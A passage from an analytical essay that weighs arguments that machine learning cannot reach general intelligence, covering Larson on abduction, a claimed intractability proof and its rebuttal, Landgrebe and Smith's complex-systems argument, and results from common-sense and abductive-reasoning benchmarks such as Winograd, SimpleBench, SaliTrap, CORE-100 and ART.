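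**Is machine learning limited to induction?** Training looks inductive. Pietsch argues in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that language models infer general relationships from a vast number of particular cases, without any built-in assumptions about language. But this describes how a network gets its weights, which is a separate matter from what it then does with them.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) shows that a network can learn a method of calculation from examples. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face with 113 hours. They used about 30% of the possible sums, and the network learned to get the rest right too. When they analyzed the network, they found that it converted each number into an angle and combined the angles with formulas from trigonometry. Evolution similarly worked by trial and error and produced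 brains that can do deduction.

The second premise therefore doesn't establish what a trained model can do. Someone could still show that present networks learn no abductive method, but they would need experiments on the networks, not just a label for the training process.

Larson told TechTalks that deduction and induction cannot be combined to produce abduction, because the three are "formally distinct" and do not reduce to one another. Even if that is right as a point of logic, it doesn't follow that a program built from other operations can't do abduction. A program can sort a list by comparing and moving numbers, though neither operation is itself sorting.

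Part of abduction is in fact easy to compute. Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a hypothesis *h* given evidence *e* is proportional to how likely the evidence would be under that hypothesis, multiplied by how likely the hypothesis was beforehand:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Rain might have had a 20% chance this morning, and a visit from the tanker 5%. Rain would very rarely leave a wet street next to a dry pavement in sunshine, so that evidence might have a probability of 1% after rain and 60% after the tanker. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cause gives 0.002 for rain and 0.03 for the tanker, which makes the tanker fifteen times as likely. Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, extend this calculation to many causes at once. Floridi and colleagues accept that such networks effectively infer the best explanation when doctors use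 them for diagnosis, but Larson calls them "abduction in name only".

Larson has a better point about where the hypotheses come from. In the calculation I supplied rain and the tanker myself, and a Bayesian network also chooses among causes that its designers have put in. William Dembski, whose review Mind Matters quotes in *No AI Overlords?*, notes that the range of possible hypotheses is virtually infinite. People somehow find the few relevant ones, and in 2021 Dembski thought nobody had any idea how a computer could do it. That was a reasonable description of Bayesian networks but a poor one of language models, which suggest causes for a wet street without being given a list. They have learned which explanations tend to go with which circumstances rather than searching an infinite set, and perhaps people do something similar.

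### Abduction in name only?

In the 1980s and 1990s, some programs tried to do abduction with logic. Larson rejected them as variants of deduction, and he rejected Bayesian networks as variants of induction. If he would classify any program in one of these ways, however well it explained things, then his third premise is a decision about how to use the word "abduction" and doesn't predict what machines will be able to do.

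Floridi and colleagues make a similar argument about language models, which they say have only an "abductive appearance". In their example, a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thick engine oil and settles on the battery, as a mechanic might. In their view, it is only stringing together likely sentences, because its training text contains many such explanations. They add that people who see smoke infer a real fire, whereas a model predicts the word "fire".

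They anticipate the reply that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks. They answer that similar problems may have appeared in the training data, and they attribute the steady improvement between versions to closer imitation of human language. Adding an "abduction engine", they say, "would only reinforce our point", since it would mean the original model had needed one. They therefore treat failure as evidence for their thesis but don't count success or improvement as evidence against it.

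Two of their claims can be tested, though. The first is that models will fail in situations unlike anything in the training text, where a person would adapt. The second is that models propose explanations but can't check them. A contributor to *AI and abduction*, a discussion on a mailing list for Peirce scholars, also says that models can't check their explanations, but has no doubt that machine learning performs abduction. On this view, abduction is guesswork, most of it trivial and often wrong, and the models can't tell which of their claims are guesses.

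That complaint applies to a model that only answers questions. An agent that suspects a faulty line of code can change the line, run the program and see whether the error disappears. Floridi and colleagues say that adding such tools proves their point about the model itself. They may be right, but a claim about what AI can achieve has to cover the whole system, including its tools. They also stress that the system still produces its text one token at a time, but this matters little, since a mechanic also writes a report one word at a time.

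Larson's complaint that AI researchers neglect abduction is also out of date. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Adim and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature on abduction in language models, and researchers now test for it directly, as in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026).

Larson has softened his position somewhat. In *After AI*, an essay written around 2026, he calls the progress in his own field of language processing "a quantum jump". He says Anthropic's models "impressively" answered the hard language questions he had included in his 2021 book as challenges for AI. He also says Anthropic had used the book as training data, which may have helped the models with those questions.

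He is now disappointed because he thinks researchers learned nothing interesting about human intelligence when they removed a constraint on how networks read text and added enormous amounts of computing power and data. He may well be right, but this is a different objection from the one in the book. Engineers can build a working machine without understanding why it works, and a superintelligence could exist even if it taught us nothing about ourselves.

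Larson also stands by his older conclusion. In *5 More Mistakes About AI*, he calls talk of a coming AGI "off the mark". He argues that benchmarks are closed worlds, with the problems and the acceptable answers fixed in advance. He says scores on the ARC tests have risen sharply because researchers optimise for them, not because the systems are acquiring common sense. He expects performance to fall when a task is vague or the criteria for success are not fixed. This claim is more useful than the one about inference, because a system that handled vague tasks well would refute it.

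### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Larson argued only that nobody knows a path to AGI. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have proved that learning from data is a hopeless one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and free use of any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation *s* and something a person did in it, drawn from a distribution *D*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that does slightly better than chance at behaving as people might:

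Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *Bₛ* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable, which means, on standard assumptions in computer science, that the work needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given a source of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to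 be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could feed it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it several times, and test each resulting program on new examples. If any of them beat chance, a perfect program must exist. If none did, we could be almost sure that no perfect program exists. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

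Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that behaves unlike people in a huge number of situations. In their view, anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the flaw and explains it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). In the description of the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, so we can't assume it would work on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance.

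He shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out things machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so we could replace human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection for training image classifiers. The same steps would prove that no machine can learn to classify them, although machines have done so since 2012. They would even prove that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

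Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that no efficient method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. For instance, no known method could learn to predict labels generated by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is far more regular than such labels. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. Yudkowsky's answer to the "no free lunch" theorem, that a learning method only has to suit the patterns that actually occur, applies here too.

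Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so some human behaviour may be unlearnable. But people do long calculations on paper, and a calculation is easier to learn when the learner sees the intermediate steps. If the secret key is missing from the data, no human could predict the encrypted message, so an AI doesn't have to predict it to match us.

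He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, but I think his objection is decisive because it removes the only link between the theorem and people. Even a repaired theorem would only describe how the difficulty grows as situations get longer without limit. Someone would still have to show that the situations people actually deal with are already too long.

Claims that a system *has* reached AGI depend on how much weight each task gets, as in Kelly's comparison of squirrels and laureates. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that the average score a system can guarantee, however a set of tasks is weighted, equals its score on its worst task. A system that scores 95% on nine tasks and 10% on a tenth can guarantee only 10%, because the tenth task might get all the weight.

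### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also think that AGI is mathematically impossible, but for a reason unrelated to learning from samples. When the first edition of their book came out, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) summed up its message about machines surpassing human intelligence as "not by 2025, not ever". The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keeps the core argument that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

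They use "complex" to describe systems with seven features, which Simon (2023) lists in a review of the first edition. For example, a complex system's parts and boundaries change over time, and a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down. Its past averages are a poor guide to its future. It is also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start become large ones later. The weather and the stock market are standard examples.

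Simon finds two arguments in the book. One is that a machine would need accurate models of the world's complex systems to cope with them as people do. But people have no such models. Nobody can say whether it will rain a week from Saturday, and our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for coping, machines can use them too. If they aren't, people don't cope either, and a machine that failed would be no worse than us.

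The other argument is that a machine would have to emulate the human brain to be as intelligent as a person, and that the brain is too complex to emulate. Simon replies that copying a particular complex system is much harder than making another one of the same type. We can't predict exactly where a given hurricane will come ashore, but we can build a model that behaves the way hurricanes do.

A very simple equation shows the difference. Start with a number between 0 and 1 and keep applying the rule

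x → 4x(1 − x)

Two starting values that differ by one part in ten billion soon lead to unrelated sequences, because the gap doubles at each step on average and is as large as the numbers themselves after about 33 steps. Even an error this small in measuring the starting value therefore makes the fortieth value impossible to predict. Yet any computer can produce a new sequence with the same statistical character. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a brain is different, because its statistics change over time and those of the equation do not. But then they have to show that intelligence depends on such changes, and Simon sees no clear reason why a digital system couldn't have them as well. The weights of a neural network keep changing during training, for example, and training can be chaotic.

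William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, questions whether anyone needs to emulate a brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes an emulation, which does something in the same way as the original, from a simulation, which only has to get the same results. Most AI researchers would be content with a simulation. Landgrebe and Smith ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof from self-driving cars, but human drivers don't offer that either. A car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than people do.

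Rapaport also points out that the two authors rule out only the mathematical models now known. To justify "never", they would have to show that no other kind is possible, and they don't. I find his point about emulation more damaging, because it removes the need for a perfect model of the brain, whatever models mathematicians develop.

The book's claims about language are the most vulnerable to later developments in AI. In the first edition, as Rapaport quotes them, Landgrebe and Smith called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argued that machines would not master it because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Developers have since trained models on samples of human writing, and those models can converse on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith kept a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language"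 in the 2025 edition. They can still deny that fluent conversation amounts to mastery, but that defence depends heavily on how often the models misunderstand ordinary sentences, which cannot be derived from a theorem about complex systems.

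## Controlled tests of common sense

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using sentences like it to test machine intelligence. A chatbot can get through a conversation by joking and changing the subject, but its answer to a question about a pronoun is either right or wrong. Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern set out the rules in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012).

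### How machines passed the Winograd test

A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences. Each contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two parties, and changing a word or two changes the right answer, as "feared" and "advocated" do for the councilmen. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a program that always picks the first party gets exactly half the questions right. The three designers also rejected pairs in which the meaning of one word gives the answer away. In their example of a bad pair, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant in one sentence and carcinogenic in the other. Pills can't be pregnant, so a reader can answer without thinking about the situation.

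The 2020 Mind Matters article put the best systems of 2016 at about 60%, close to the 58% that the best program scored at a contest in New York in July 2016. But that score came from a qualifying round of 60 ordinary pronoun problems, not Winograd schemas. Some of the problems had more than two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 45%, not 50%. No program did well enough to reach the second round, which would have used the schemas.

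The figure was also out of date by the time the article appeared. To test a language model, a researcher writes the sentence twice, replacing the pronoun with each party in turn, and counts the version the model gives the higher probability as its answer. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le got 63.7% this way in 2018 on the standard collection of 273 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in early 2019. That November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a model further on about 44,000 similar problems and got 90.1%. People score about 92%, so machines had nearly matched them on the article's main example three months before Mind Matters published it.

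In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis and Morgenstern, writing with Gary Marcus and others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but did not conclude that they had acquired common sense. They thought the test had measured less than they had hoped. One weakness is that word associations can give away the answer. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. People often write about removing trees and repairing roofs, so a model can answer without understanding the accident. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 questions had a giveaway of this kind.

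That is too few to explain a score of 90%, but Elazar and colleagues identified a broader problem in 2021. The usual scoring gives half credit to a model that always picks the councilmen, whatever the verb. When they gave credit only if a model got both sentences of a pair right, scores fell.

These are good reasons not to equate passing the test with having common sense. But the article's claim that data-driven AI can make no headway still fails, because data-driven systems went from a little above chance to nearly human scores in about three years on the questions the article itself used as its measure.

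### SimpleBench and its nine people

Later tests describe whole situations. The best known is SimpleBench, described in *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social behaviour, along with some trick questions. Freethink reported in 2024 that one type of question depends on realising that things fall off a plate if nothing holds them there. Most of the questions are private, which guards against contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data).

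According to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SimpleBench*, each model answers 213 six-option questions and is instructed to "always pick the most realistic answer". Its score is the average of five runs. Random guessing would score about 17%. The small model GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, so the wrong options must have been attractive.

| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
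| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% (reported) |
| Human baseline | Nine people | 83.7% |

The date of the June result comes from Doroshenko's newsletter, which recorded Claude Fable overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%. The September score is less secure because it comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard that a browser company made on September 8, labelling the figures unverified. The copy also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. In mid-November, the introduction on SimpleBench's own site still gave Claude Fable's 81.9% as the top score and said that people outperformed every model.

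Which figure is right matters less than it seems, because the human baseline is so rough. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers in total. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% range for people is then about 79% to 89%, and it should really be wider, since nine people may not be typical. Both 81.9% and 86.6% fall inside it. The best models are now about as good at these questions as the people in the sample, and the test can't show which group is ahead.

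According to an early version of the SimpleBench site, people could score over 90%. On the measured average, they disagreed with the official answer about one time in six, so a model's remaining errors may be partly due to problems with the questions. The rise in model scores from 41.7% is much too large to be explained by such problems. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because most of the questions are private.

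### The car wash question

In February 2026 a much shorter question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 were wrong every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

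Ten right answers in a row are good evidence that a model is reliable, but not proof, because a model that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

When Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback online, asked 10,000 people the question, only 71.5% said "drive", although Wunderlich writes that any human instinctively knows the answer. Some of the others surely weren't paying attention, but inattention could explain all the errors only if 57% of the participants had pressed a button at random, since half of those would have hit "drive" by luck. It is more likely that many people were misled by the short distance, as the models were, or understood the question differently.

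GPT-5's seven out of ten and the 71.5% for people, which Wunderlich compares, measure different things. GPT-5's answer changed from one run to the next. The human figure is the share of people who were right on a single attempt, so it doesn't show whether any of them would have answered differently if asked again.

A right answer can rest on bad reasoning. Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" on the first try, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and growing food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk.

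### Larger sets of trick questions

One question can't show how widespread a weakness is. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, wrote 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a different trap. In one question, the user's internet connection is down, and the model must choose between googling the solution and phoning the provider. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 80.3% when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and the newer GPT-5.4 70.7%. The models averaged 40% on questions like the car wash one, which were among the hardest.

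Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people but had no human baseline, which is a serious gap given the car wash result. Every model got the same three questions wrong every time, which could mean that the models share a blind spot or that the official answers are debatable. The results for single categories are also fragile. Extended reasoning apparently lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 27 points, but that category has only five questions, and Tang's totals imply three answers to each, so the drop amounts to four answers out of 15.

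*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a much larger and harder set. Each of its 1,145 items is a request for help with an impossible task, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, with at most 8 kilograms per trip and at 8 yuan per trip. The right answer is that the sand would run out of the bottom, but it is tempting to calculate 38 trips and 304 yuan.

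The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models scored below 30%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They kept an item only if at least one of four strong models had failed on it, and they rewrote many items that the models had found too easy. Those four models, including Claude Opus 4.7, were also among the 12 tested, so this selection lowered their scores.

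The scoring is also strict, because a response passes only if it identifies the problem early and declines to do the calculation. In 44% of its responses, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 pointed out that the task was impossible and then did it anyway, which counts as a failure. If we add those responses to its passes, GLM-5.1 identified the problem 71% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (68%), although it passed only half as often. Much of the difference in their pass rates therefore comes from how willing they are to refuse a user's request.

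### Removing the catch

Every SaliTrap item has a catch, so a model could do well by objecting to everything. Similarly, a model that recommends driving whenever someone asks "walk or drive?" will get the car wash question right without taking the car into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each question with a version that has no catch. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the sensible answer is to walk, so a model that chose "drive" because the car needed washing should change its answer.

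They began with seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in 14 steps. They did this for trips to a car wash, where driving is always right, and for trips to a coffee shop, where it depends on the distance. After each question they added the word "Final:" and measured the probabilities of the two possible next words. Their score is

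s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. A score of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about nine to one, and a score of zero to even odds.

Li and colleagues found that the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score in all seven models. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its car wash score would be negative at every distance and would barely change. The correlation between the car wash and coffee shop curves was between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. Two other errands, filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre, gave similar results.

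| Model | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | First distance at which it drives for coffee | First distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, having a car to wash lowers the score by 3.5 at 10 metres. That is a large change in the odds, but the model favours walking so strongly at short range that it still gives the wrong answer. In six of the seven models, the car shifts the score in the right direction but not far enough to correct the answer.

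GPT-OSS-120B chose driving at every distance. Li and colleagues think it was making the same kind of trade-off as the others, with a weaker preference for walking, because its score also fell as the distance grew. This inference is less convincing, because even someone who is 99% sure that the car has to be there should be slightly more confident about driving at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres, since nobody would walk 10 kilometres even if the car weren't needed. A score that changes with distance but always favours driving is therefore compatible with good reasoning under a little uncertainty.

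The sweeps also measure immediate answers, since the models write nothing first. In Wunderlich's test, where models had to give a reason, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once in ten tries. The distances and wording differed slightly, but the contrast suggests that the sweeps are a poor guide to how a model answers when it writes out its reasoning.

### CORE-100 and paired scoring

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial models with CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday decisions. Each has an Active version, in which an unstated constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which a small edit removes the constraint. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The model chooses between an action that respects the constraint and one that makes sense only without it.

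They wrote 141 candidate pairs and had five people judge every version of each. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two other people confirmed that the edit had changed only the intended fact. They fixed the set before showing it to any model, so unlike SaliTrap, it doesn't favour questions that models get wrong. Each of ten models then answered each version seven times.

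Let pA be the share of Active answers that choose the constraint-respecting action, and pR the share of Removed answers that choose the same action. A high pA is good and a high pR is bad. The main measure is selectivity:

S = pA − pR

A model that always respects the constraint when it applies and ignores it when it doesn't has an S of 1. A model that chooses the same action regardless has an S of 0. To put this on the scale of an accuracy score, Li and colleagues average the accuracy on the two versions, which they call selective balanced accuracy:

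SBA = ½(pA + (1 − pR)) = (1 + S)/2

Claude Opus 4.6 had a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so

S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and SBA = (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91

The human raters had a pA of 0.96 and a pR of 0.10, so

S = 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86 and SBA = (1 + 0.86)/2 = 0.93

(Without rounding, the raters' S is 0.867.) An ordinary benchmark would contain only the Active questions, on which Claude scored 100% and people 96%. When both versions count, people are slightly ahead. Claude never missed a constraint, but on 19 of the 100 pairs it usually answered as though the constraint were still there after the edit had removed it.

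The gap between ordinary accuracy and the paired score follows from the definitions:

pA − SBA = ½(pR − (1 − pA))

The term pR is the rate at which a model applies a constraint that isn't there, and 1 − pA is the rate at which it misses one that is. Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high whenever the first error is more common than the second, as it was for all ten models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is too high by (0.18 − 0)/2, or 9 points. For GPT-5.4, which missed 8% of real constraints and applied 31% of absent ones, it is too high by 11 points. For the raters, it is too high by only about 3 points.

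Selectivity treats the two errors as equally bad, though one can be worse in practice. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to the car wash to get the car cleaned wastes the trip. For practical advice, a model that is too cautious may therefore be better than its S suggests. But the equal weighting is fair when S is used as evidence of whether the model understands the situation.

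DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity, at 0.876, just above the raters' 0.867. The 95% interval for its score runs from 0.82 to 0.92, so the difference is far too small to show that the model has better judgement than people. The human figure is also inflated, because pairs were kept only if at least 80% of these same raters agreed on each version. A new group of people might score lower.

This also weakens Li and colleagues' finding that nine of the ten models were less selective than people, because the intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include 0.867. Only six models clearly score below the raters, from Kimi K2.5 at 0.795 down to Llama 4 Scout at 0.410. On short everyday decisions with two options, the best models of mid-2026 were roughly level with a favourable sample of human judgements.

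Li and colleagues write that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem, but their results vary greatly by model. Sixteen of the 100 decisions require an object to be present at the destination. On the Active versions of these, Llama 4 Scout was right 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. The viral question may have been in the models' training data and helped them, but these situations were new.

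### Missing knowledge, unreliable use or bad questions

Ambiguous or misleading questions explain some of the failures. More than a quarter of people got the car wash question wrong, and nobody knows how people would do on BrainBench or SaliTrap. But the raters of CORE-100 agreed strongly on every question, and most of the models still made more mistakes than the raters did.

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for most of the remaining failures. Wu and colleagues took the SaliTrap responses in which four models had recognized that the task was impossible but proceeded anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central claim was feasible. The models correctly rejected it 90% to 97% of the time. However, this result is unsurprising because the models had already identified the problem in their original responses. The experiment also excluded responses that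 never raised an objection.

Wu and colleagues covered those in a different experiment, in which they told two models to check, before answering, whether the tools and conditions were suitable for the task. The share of responses that raised no objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instruction didn't supply facts such as that a funnel has a hole in the bottom, so the models must already have had most of the facts they needed.

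Some of that improvement may be general suspicion, because SaliTrap has no feasible tasks on which a suspicious model would lose marks. Li and colleagues found that prompts can cause such suspicion. When they told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, it applied constraints that weren't there about 5 percentage points more often and did no better on real ones. Another prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most important resource was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. But suspicion can't explain all of the gain on SaliTrap, because GLM-5.1's pass rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and a pass requires a sound explanation of what is wrong.

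Adding a hint to the question gives similar evidence. When Li and colleagues stated the constraint, for instance by adding that the couch was too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on the Active questions rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant remark of the same length, about the colour of the couch, made no difference. The model could draw the right conclusion from the constraint but often failed to supply it when the question left it out.

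Four models took both CORE-100 and SaliTrap, and the two tests rank them in almost the opposite order.

| Model | Selectivity on CORE-100 | Traps avoided on SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 41.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is excellent at CORE-100 but bad at SaliTrap, and a difference in everyday knowledge could hardly explain the gap. CORE-100 gives the model two options, one of which is the right action. In SaliTrap, the model has to think of the objection itself and then refuse the user's request. Unreliable use of knowledge therefore best fits the evidence, and how unreliable a model looks depends heavily on the task.

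These results partly fit Larson's prediction that performance will fall when a task doesn't fix the acceptable answers in advance. They don't support the much stronger claim in the 2020 article, because a system that had made no headway on common sense would not do better after a general reminder to check its assumptions, or match people on any of these tests.

Neither Li's team nor Wu's tested the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, which lead SimpleBench in Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard. The newest models they tested date from the first half of 2026. The most useful next study would be a paired test of the newest models that uses open-ended answers, mixes impossible tasks with feasible ones, and gives the same questions to a new group of people.

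## Tests of finding the best explanation

If Larson's argument about inference is right, machines will fail at abduction. Researchers test abduction in two ways. In hypothesis generation, a system gets some observations and has to come up with an explanation. In hypothesis selection, it also gets candidate explanations and only has to pick the best one.

Selecting an explanation is the easier test because someone has already narrowed a practically endless range of possibilities to a handful. With two options, guessing is right about half the time. A system can also reject a bad option without being able to think of the good one.

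The critics care mostly about generating hypotheses. Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new ideas". According to the April 2026 survey by Salimi and colleagues, most scholars think he meant forming hypotheses, whereas the philosopher Gilbert Harman's later "inference to the best explanation" is mainly about choosing between them. Larson and Dembski complained that nobody knew how a computer could find the few relevant hypotheses, so a high score on choosing between hypotheses doesn't address their complaint.

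### Two observations and two hypotheses

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, introduced ART, a collection of about 20,000 very short stories with the middle missing. One item, lightly reworded, goes like this:

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| First observation | Alec has a job at a renaissance fair |
| Second observation | The performers had to pretend it was part of the act |
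| Hypothesis A | Alec jumped up in front of everybody |
| Hypothesis B | Alec's phone rang in the middle of a performance |

The answer is B. A ringing phone is out of place at a Renaissance fair, so the performers would need to cover for it. The reader has to supply this reasoning because it isn't in the item.

To make the items, Bhagavatula and colleagues took the first and last sentences of five-sentence stories and paid people to write what might have happened in between. Other people changed up to five words of each explanation to make it implausible. A filter then kept the pairs that were hard for BERT, a language model from Google, to tell apart.

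A good answer has to take both observations into account together. For a hypothesis *h* and two observations, O₁ and O₂, Bayes' theorem becomes

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

Suppose Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude or the shop had only corn tortillas. For a shopper chosen at random, a rude cashier is the more likely cause of frustration. The lack of flour tortillas is the better explanation here only because Carl wanted them, which is why the first term contains O₁ as well as *h*.

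In 2019 the best version of BERT chose the correct hypothesis 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. A version that saw only the two hypotheses, and not the observations, was still right 59.5% of the time, so about half of BERT's lead over guessing could have come from the wording of the hypotheses alone. When models had to write their own explanations, human judges accepted 45% of the best model's and 96% of those written by people.

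### The same items for people and models

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, September 2026) compared 120 people with eight models, seven of them reasoning models, on 160 ART items. Each person answered 40 items. People were right 78.8% of the time, and the models scored between 82.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 89.4% (DeepSeek R1).

The human score is much lower than the 91.4% from 2019, but that older figure is the accuracy of a majority vote among three people. If three people are each right 78.8% of the time and err independently, their majority is right

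0.788³ + 3 × 0.788² × 0.212 ≈ 0.88

or 88% of the time, which accounts for most of the difference. Arthur also told participants to answer as quickly as they could while remaining accurate. This matters for how we read other results. Salimi and colleagues' survey puts GPT-5.4 at 87.2% on ART and concludes that it is still behind people, but it is behind a committee of three and probably ahead of most individuals.

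Arthur also compared people's effort, measured by response time, with models' effort, measured by the number of tokens they wrote while reasoning. After controlling for the length of each item, the two were correlated for every model. The correlation ranged from 0.20 for DeepSeek V3, the only one that wasn't a reasoning model, to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. A correlation of 0.55 means the model's effort accounts for about 30% of the remaining variation in people's response times.

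People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items DeepSeek R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would have got nearly everything right. That seems a fair argument against wholesale memorisation, though Arthur accepts that the models may have seen some ART items in training.

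It is weaker evidence that models and people reason alike. When people score 48% on a question with two options, they do no better than chance, and the official answer may be no better than the other one. An ambiguous question would slow down any careful reasoner and lead many to the "wrong" answer, whatever method they used.

### Selection and generation in AbductionBench

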